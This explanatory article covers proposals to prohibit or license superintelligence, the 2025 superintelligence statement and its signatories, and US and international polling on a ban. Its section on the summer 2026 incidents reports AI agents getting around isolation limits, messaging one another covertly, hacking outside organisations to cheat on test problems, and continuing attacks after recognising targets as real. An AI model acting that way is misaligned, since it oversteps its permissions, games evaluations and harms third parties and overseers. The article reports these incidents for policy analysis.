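# Proposals to prohibit or license the development of superintelligence and AGI

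## What do these proposals cover, and where did they come from?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed laws to stop or restrict the development of AI systems that would match or surpass humans at thinking. Some of these laws would ban such systems outright. Others would require developers to get a regulator's approval first, or would base a company's duties on the purpose for which it sells a system. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the United States, and Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, introduced one in the United Kingdom. Both bills take the most drastic approach, a ban on superintelligence, but they define the term differently.

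### Superintelligence, AGI and training compute

Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), usually means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a prohibition, uses a similar definition: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model could already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

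The bills define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, applies the word to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is AGI in the ordinary sense, so their ban would start well below the level that the Future of Life Institute has in mind. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Britain by the campaigning non-profit ControlAI, defines superintelligence without comparing it to humans, as a system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to neutralise, displace or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. A system as good as a competent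 lawyer, chemist and programmer would probably meet the American definition but probably not the British one.

Most of today's leading systems are general-purpose models. A general-purpose model has no one fixed use: its developer trains it on a broad mass of text, images or other data, and others then adapt it to many tasks. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time until its predictions improve. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total count of these operations, which engineers abbreviate as FLOP (floating-point operations), and for the common kind of language model they estimate it as

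C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

A compute threshold is a figure on this scale above which a legal rule applies. The best-known one is 10^25 operations, in the European Union's AI Act. Once the training of a general-purpose model passes that figure, European regulators presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just exceed the threshold. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 800 years to train it, while ten thousand of them would need a month. Work on that scale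 needs a data centre, which is hard to hide, and a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. The figure is a poor guide to the finished system's abilities, which also depend on the data and the training method. None of the three definitions of superintelligence above contains a compute figure.

### Four legal forms

Most proposals take one of four forms or combine several. The table shows what each form allows by default, who has the burden of proof, and whether the rule applies to training, release or use.

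| Form | Lawful by default? | Who must prove what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No, and no developer can apply for permission | The state must prove that a system or project falls within the forbidden class | From development onwards |
| Pause | Not until a set date, or until a new regime starts | No developer has to prove anything; legislators or a new regulator must get the rules ready | Usually at training |
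| Licensing | Not until a regulator approves | The developer must show that its system meets the standard | Before training, before release, or both |
| Intended-purpose regulation | Yes, with duties that depend on the declared use | The provider must declare a purpose and, for risky uses, show that the system meets the requirements | At release and in use |

A prohibition can be weaker than a licensing rule in a doubtful case because of the burden of proof. A licensing rule keeps a system off the market until its developer has satisfied the regulator, so doubt counts against the developer. Under a prohibition with criminal penalties, doubt about whether a project would ever produce superintelligence helps the defendant. ControlAI tried to avoid this problem in its draft by making reckless as well as intentional development an offence, and by restricting precursors. These are resources and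 capabilities, such as compute or skill at cyberattacks, that could lead to superintelligence and that an inspector can look for now.

Some prohibitions are conditional, with stated terms for lifting them. The October 2025 statement proposes one of these, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that it called for a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He has a point, since a conditional prohibition resembles licensing. But a licence applicant has to satisfy one regulator about one system, while under the statement no developer could go ahead until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it.

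A pause postpones the decision, and its effect depends on what ends it. It can end on a set date, whether or not anyone is ready, or after an event that may take years to happen, such as the opening of a new agency. For example, an earlier bill by Sanders, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee on 25 March, would bar new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

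Intended-purpose regulation, by contrast, lets a company build what it likes and bases its obligations on the use it declares. Under the EU's AI Act, software for screening job applicants carries heavy obligations, while software for sorting holiday photographs carries almost none. This approach suits products that do one job, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare.

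A single bill can combine a prohibition, a pause and licensing, with each applying to a different class of system or a different period. US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

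### From open letters to bills

The campaign's first prominent demand was directed at companies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents for restraint. More than 1,100 people signed within a week, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

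Fortune (2023) noted that the letter's signatories wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also did not say how to measure whether one system was more powerful than another, though a compute threshold would at least have given a number. The Decoder concluded in 2025 that the letter had had no impact on the industry's pace.

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, two months after the letter, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Signing committed the chief executives to little, because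 the sentence contains no measure, no deadline and no named party who has to act. But it put on record that the people building the most advanced systems thought extinction was a risk worth naming. Three years later, Sanders used admissions of this sort when he argued that the companies' own leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology.

Campaigners had by then turned to legislators. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter supporting licensing in the United States. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The call for a prohibition followed in October 2025, Sanders's data-centre bill in March 2026, and the two bills against superintelligence itself in September 2026.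 Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between the data-centre bill and the September bills, three companies disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents attack practice targets. It intended the agents to work offline and mostly separately, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions. They left one another messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most of this was an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to test problems, many of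 which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", but it had failed to act on earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several others. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the weeks of missed warnings before that.

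The news led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner had left an internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out, although Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. The company therefore regards the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, that is, of their training to behave as intended. That reading is convenient for Anthropic, and one of its own findings is evidence against it. In all four runs against one company, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written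 reasoning and continued the attack. MeriTalk reported that a misconfigured test at Meta also gave a model internet access, and that the model hacked another company.

The sponsors of both bills cited the summer's events in arguing for them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, groups the three companies' cases together as AI "escaping human control", a phrase that fits OpenAI's case much better than the other two. Sobel wrote of "an early warning shot" in his argument for action, and Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, discusses Sobel's bill in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. Sanders's office also quoted past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That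 complaint is overstated, since OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the attack and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspect transcripts. The sponsors' better argument for a law is that each company decided for itself when to stop and can decide for itself when to resume.

The incidents are indirect evidence for a ban on superintelligence. They show that developers failed to contain present-day models, but using them to argue for a prohibition also requires the premise that containment becomes harder as systems become more capable. The two fullest accounts give conflicting evidence on that premise. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier methods as they put more reasoning into a task. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though the company warns against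 reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

The incidents bear more directly on when a rule should apply. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A licence required only before release would not have covered it, and neither would duties that depend on a declared purpose.

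## What does the October 2025 statement ask for, and who signed it?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single 30-word sentence, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until the idea has "strong public buy-in" and there is also "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and AI researcher.

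In a context note above the sentence, the institute grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but objects that many leading companies also mean to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the fears this raises: loss of people's economic role, civil liberties and control over events, threats to national security, and possibly extinction. The institute's stated purpose was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. For an opinion to be common knowledge, people must know that others share it. A senator with private doubts is more likely to voice them if many other people are known to have them too.

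The institute did not define superintelligence consistently. Its context note describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the later online copy of the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not manage a long project might meet only the looser definition. The statement covers development, so a laboratory that built a superintelligence would break the rule even if it never released it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) instead described a ban until the technology can be "deployed safely".

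### A narrower target and no end date

The 2025 statement would leave ordinary AI development alone, unlike the six-month pause the institute sought in its 2023 letter, which would have halted the leading companies' main work. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who signed the statement, interprets it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as a ban on anything with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, at least under present conditions. He had declined to sign the 2023 letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI as a supporter of an immediate pause. He adds that the loudest critics of the new statement did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so in their own view a sensible version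 of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

That argument works only if developers can tell in advance which projects might cross the line. One signatory, commenting under Mowshowitz's post, doubted that they can and wanted the prohibition to cover AGI as well. He argued that the owner of an uploaded human mind that never needs to sleep could turn it into a superintelligence just by adding hardware to run it faster or run many copies. Another reader sympathised but replied that too few people yet agreed on stopping AGI for a statement that included it to be useful.

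The 2025 text also has no end date, so the prohibition would last until both conditions hold, which may never happen. Unlike the 2023 letter, the text is not addressed to anyone. One defender argued that the statement need not lead to a law, since scientists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975 without one. Tegmark clearly has laws in mind, though he wants to leave their wording until later.

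### The signatories

The table groups some of the best-known names from the press release, Mowshowitz's post and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao |
| Nobel laureates, as the institute counts them | Hinton, Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather, Daron Acemoğlu, Beatrice Fihn |
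| Former military and security officials | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Jon Wolfsthal, formerly of the National Security Council |
| Politicians and political broadcasters | Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
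| Faith leaders | The evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
| Business people | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, and the AI company executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang |
| Artists and other public figures | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am; Prince Harry and Meghan |
| Laboratory employees | Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whom the newsletter does not name |

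The institute counted five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of October. Its newsletter also mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties but no sitting ones, although Mowshowitz quotes Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman, among the signatories. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers recruited Bannon and Beck to reach Trump's supporters while his White House was working to reduce limits on AI.

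These people signed for different reasons. In Liron Shapira's 2025 podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark described what many of the early signatories had told him. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, whether the government fell to a foreign power or to a machine. Bannon worried that workers made redundant by AI would have to live on handouts. Tegmark said that Bernie Sanders shared this worry, but neither the press release nor the newsletter lists Sanders as a signatory. Faith leaders objected that superintelligence threatened human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says in the introduction to the podcast's *Superintelligence* episode that he signed because he opposes a rush, especially through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones with little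 human involvement.

The signatories disagree about whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence. In the press release, Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Fry wrote that such a machine would by definition be a power that humans could neither understand nor control, in which case the scientific condition could never be met. Moore called the project immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and safety research could not answer the first two objections. All three men can accept the statement because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition without saying whether it should be lifted.

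None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed, though Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally invited all of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023. Elon Musk had signed that year's pause letter before he launched his own laboratory, xAI, and as its head he would be among those Tegmark invited.

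Tegmark divides people who worry about AI safety into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race, and he believes that the statement separates the two camps. It does so imperfectly, since someone at one of the top companies told him that he would have signed if he had not feared the professional consequences. Tegmark therefore invited employees to send him signatures that would become valid only after as many colleagues as they specified had also signed. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI replied that nobody there would suffer for signing. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 extinction warning, said that he would happily have signed this statement too if safety had been its only condition.

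### Counting the signatures

Over 800 people had signed the statement when the institute released it. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 in its coverage of the launch, and the institute announced more than 15,000 the same day. Mowshowitz found 32,214 when he wrote his post. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave a figure of over 50,000. By the end of October the institute had almost 65,000, which its newsletter headline rounded up to "over 65,000". Chesterman's 2026 book chapter on law and superintelligence, *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives a total of about 68,000 in late 2025.

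The Future of Life Institute's later figures conflict. Its list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, but a July 2026 copy of the statement's website showed 71,390. The lower figure is close to Chesterman's, so it may be an old count that the website was still displaying. "At least 71,000" is the safest description of the total.

The institute says it confirms each published signature on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data team review the name. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly said they signed. Of the 71,390 signatures, 5,000 came through a parallel petition run by Ekō, a campaigning organisation. A forum user called plex remarked on launch day that Ekō seemed to check names less thoroughly. Even if every signature is genuine, the total is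 weak evidence of what experts think, because anyone could sign. The named scientists are better evidence, though they are self-selected and do not represent their field.

### Who decides that there is a scientific consensus?

The statement does not specify who would certify the consensus or what percentage of agreement it would require. In the debate, Tegmark called for a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. A company would have to present a quantitative case for its system, and independent experts with no financial stake would weigh the harms against the benefits. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

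An expert panel's approval is not a scientific consensus, though, because a panel of nine could approve a system that most of the field considered reckless.

The signatories also disagree about how safe the technology must be. Bengio wants researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone tries to misuse them. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk. Informed people in general disagree far more. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent unless the United States creates something like an FDA for AI. Dean Ball, his opponent in the debate, put the chance that AI systems will seize control and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. The two were not estimating exactly the same event, but with views this far apart, the meaning of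 "broad" matters. The ban will last much longer if a quarter of the field can block its removal than if a bare majority can lift it.

Two details of the wording make the condition even harder to meet. "Safely and controllably" sets two requirements, and a machine that treated people well but that nobody could switch off would meet only one of them. The scientists would also have to agree that the work "will be done" safely, which means predicting how an organisation will behave as well as judging a method. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions that the company had relied on. After that, a scientist could trust a safety technique and still doubt that a company would apply it properly.

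Ball's main objection is that a ban on development would prevent researchers from finding out whether a superintelligence is safe. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He argues that researchers cannot establish safety by speculation and have to build a superintelligence, or large parts of it, and study it under constraint. A government could exempt one approved group, but that group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball also considers dangerous. He said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence, but that the "until proven safe" part troubled him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement and had assumed that it included the conditions as a concession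 to people like Ball.

Some evidence can come from theory, without building a superintelligence. Tegmark and three graduate students studied recursive scalable oversight, a method in which a weaker, trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one, and so on. They calculated that even in their most optimistic scenario, control would fail 92 per cent of the time. But it is much easier to find a flaw in a plan this way than to convince a whole field that the plan will work, because any reassuring calculation about an unbuilt machine depends on its assumptions.

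Experiments on systems just short of superintelligence are the other source of evidence. One commenter under Tegmark's post found it deeply implausible that developers could learn nothing useful from them. If he is right, Ball's dilemma is less severe, provided that the ban leaves such systems legal. Ball expects that it would not, because he fears legislators would draw the line a model or two beyond whatever is on sale. The statement has no exemption for research, which is the most serious gap in its scientific condition.

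### What would count as public buy-in?

The organisers have so far measured public buy-in by polling. The press release cites a survey of Americans, which the institute published the same day, as evidence that superintelligence lacks public support. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it approved, but that the institute had. A poll of Americans cannot show what humanity thinks, and the statement does not specify which public has to agree.

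The commenter who liked only the safety condition took "public buy-in" to mean polls or a vote. He distrusted direct democracy after living in California for decades, and he also mentioned Brexit. He believed the public had opposed some clearly good things, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and unleaded petrol. Another commenter answered that the buy-in condition requires only some way for humanity to have a say, not a referendum. The first replied that a vote was still the most likely way to find out what the public thinks.

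If the prohibition is a statute, the most natural reading is that the public would show its support through a vote by its elected legislature to repeal the ban. But the requirement of strong public support would then add almost nothing, because a legislature can repeal a law whenever it likes, with or without that support. Requiring a referendum would add a real hurdle. Polls are quicker and cheaper than legislation or a referendum, but their results depend on the wording of the questions and can change within months. The statement also doesn't specify what should happen if the public changes its mind after the ban has ended.

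Ball worries that people would use this condition to block useful technology. He imagined the nine Supreme Court justices voting in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but the outcome would not concern him, because he expects the justices would clear every model unanimously. But he thinks a body of union representatives and other interest groups, asked whether a model might eliminate jobs, could well vote against a beneficial one. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed starting with one light requirement, that companies make a good case that their system will not overthrow the US government. That would answer Mullen's concern but not Bannon's or Moore's. A reader of Mowshowitz's post went further than Ball and asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions.

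### Is it too vague to be policy?

Ball also objects to the word "superintelligence". A ban needs a statute that defines the term, and he argues that any definition would cover systems that people want. His example is a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and is better than any human at legal reasoning and coding. He expects one by about 2030 and does not think it would be inherently dangerous, but he cannot see how a definition of superintelligence would exclude it. Soon after the launch he had called the statement counterproductive and silly, in Mowshowitz's summary, and predicted that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

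The commenter who appears to work at OpenAI objected that nobody can separate work on superintelligence from work on AI in general. He expected a prohibition to drive companies and countries into secrecy, which he considered terrible for safety. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, also doubts that a law could easily define in computational terms how close a machine may come to a human mind. But he cites human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as cases where red lines exist.

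Tegmark called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He argues that countries agreed they needed a law against child pornography before experts and legislators worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. He made the same argument to Ball about child labour. The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended statements of values that come without a plan, arguing that people can work out the specifics once they know others care. He also asked why the implementation that Ball dreaded would be worse than doing nothing.

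Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and his argument is the stronger one. A ten-year-old working in a mill was clearly a case of child labour, and only borderline cases needed argument. Nobody can yet point to a superintelligence, and people disagree about which of today's projects would lead to one. The statement can still show how many people oppose a rush, as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that those people would support the same law.

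Tegmark's preferred law illustrates the problem. In the debate, he said legislators need not define superintelligence. They could instead list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not dispute it. In his closing remarks, Ball noted that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

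In March 2026 the institute helped gather a coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 34 principles. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* names Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and the progressive group Public Citizen among the declaration's supporters. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition repeated both conditions for superintelligence. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled six months later contains neither condition.

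## Does the public want a ban?

Pollsters of every kind have found that most Americans want AI development to be slower and more tightly controlled, but their results on a ban conflict. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI policy, reports a large majority for a ban and a large majority against almost the same ban among the same thousand voters. This conflict matters for the October 2025 statement, which includes "strong public buy-in" as a condition.

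### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The best-known figure, 64 per cent, comes from the statement's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which hired the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of system, reprinted in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Expert-level AI works on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and can design better AI systems. Respondents also read, in both descriptions, that supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks.

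The 64 per cent combines two answers about superhuman AI. Thirty per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the same split, and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. Another 16 per cent gave answers the pollster classed as ambiguous, and a further 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

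The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both answers in its highlights. Hardin's copy of the launch press release leaves out "never" and presents the whole 64 per cent as wanting superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on its safety. But nearly half of them had ruled it out altogether, a position closer to Sanders's permanent ban than to the conditional ban in the institute's own statement.

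Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, and about 11 per cent were content with normal business development. Together, these 16 per cent are a fairer measure of support for the status quo than the 5 per cent the press release describes as supporting the "status quo of unregulated development". Tegmark claimed from the same result that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but his figure includes those content with normal business development and everyone who was ambivalent or unsure.

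In another part of the survey, respondents rated several approaches and could support more than one. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Yet "regulation like software", a much milder idea, had more support than the pause, so at least 28 per cent of respondents must have supported both. Supporting an item on such a list means finding it acceptable, which is much weaker than preferring it.

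The institute also emphasises that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among respondents with a high knowledge score, 72 per cent gave one of the two restrictive answers on superhuman AI, against 49 per cent of those with a low score. The score came from 16 questions about what AI can already do, and respondents earned points for saying that it can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People already worried about AI would therefore tend to score well. The pattern reverses among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent of whom supported unrestricted development.

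### Polls on a ban, a pause or a government review

The AI Policy Institute first asked about superintelligence in a September 2023 YouGov poll, which Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* gives the full breakdown. Several of the most relevant polls date from September 2026, when AI was in the news almost daily. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about Sanders and Casar's bill within about a week of its announcement. The day before the results came out, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for a slower pace.

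Public First, a London research firm, conducted a poll for Politico just after that. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, gives the range across six countries. YouGov's poll for CBS News and Ipsos's for Reuters followed within days, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* report.

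The table puts quotation marks around words that respondents saw and paraphrases the rest.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute; YouGov | Early September 2023; 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no, 21% don't know | PC Gamer |
| Future of Life Institute; Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe, 16% ambiguous, 16% normally or as fast as possible | Bryson Gillette |
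| AI Policy Institute; online panels | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely US voters | "Ban" on systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", or "No regulation"? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure | AI Policy Institute |
| Same poll | Same | The same ban, or "Regulatory guardrails"? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails, 13% not sure | AI Policy Institute |
| Same poll | Same | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before they can show control of them | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure | AI Policy Institute |
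| Same poll | Same | "Required review" by the government before release, or "Voluntary review"? | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure | AI Policy Institute |
| Data for Progress | Released in September 2026; over 1,300 likely US voters | Support for a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Politico; Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pause more advanced AI to limit the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
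| Same poll, all six countries | Same dates; over 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US | Pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue for the benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |
| CBS News; YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | How should AI development proceed? | Slow down; very few want to stop it completely | CBS News |
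| Reuters; Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer | The Straits Times |

The Politico figures are the most useful for opinion outside the United States, because all six samples answered the same question at the same time. About half of the respondents in each of the six countries, including Britain, favoured a pause, which was a plurality or a very narrow majority. None of the six publics was much keener on a pause than the Americans, so a government that wanted an international pause would find similar support in neighbouring countries. However, the question was about more powerful AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Britons support Sobel's bill.

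### Almost the same ban, two results

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the best evidence on how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. It asked two questions about a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. In one question, the alternative was no regulation, with only users responsible for anything illegal. In the other, it was a requirement that companies build in safety measures against extreme risks.

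Support for the ban fell from 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when the alternative was guardrails. That 42-point drop is ten times the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points. At least two-thirds of the voters who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. Support fell from 73 per cent to 26 among Democrats and from 56 to 18 among Republicans.

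In the first question, the ban was the only answer open to a voter who wanted any safeguards. The second question described guardrails that would prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter who accepted this description had little reason left to want a ban. Supporters of prohibition doubt that such guardrails would work. The proposed ban would also have stopped every system stronger than today's, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. A narrower ban on superintelligence alone might have received more than 21 per cent support.

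Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 per cent of respondents would ban a local data centre if it would otherwise be built without any rules specific to AI. That fell to 38 per cent if it would otherwise be built with safeguards.

Support for government oversight held up much better. The institute asked voters about it in eight ways, most of which included an opposing argument, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Because a majority favoured oversight in every version, the results probably reflect a real opinion. Sixty-eight per cent preferred a formal safety review, modelled on drug approval, to light-touch oversight, even after reading that regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation.

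But it is not quite support for licensing. Respondents to the question about required review were told that companies must submit their models to the government, but not that the government could refuse permission. Both questions were also about public release, so they are no evidence of whether voters want a licence to be required before training.

### What else moves the numbers

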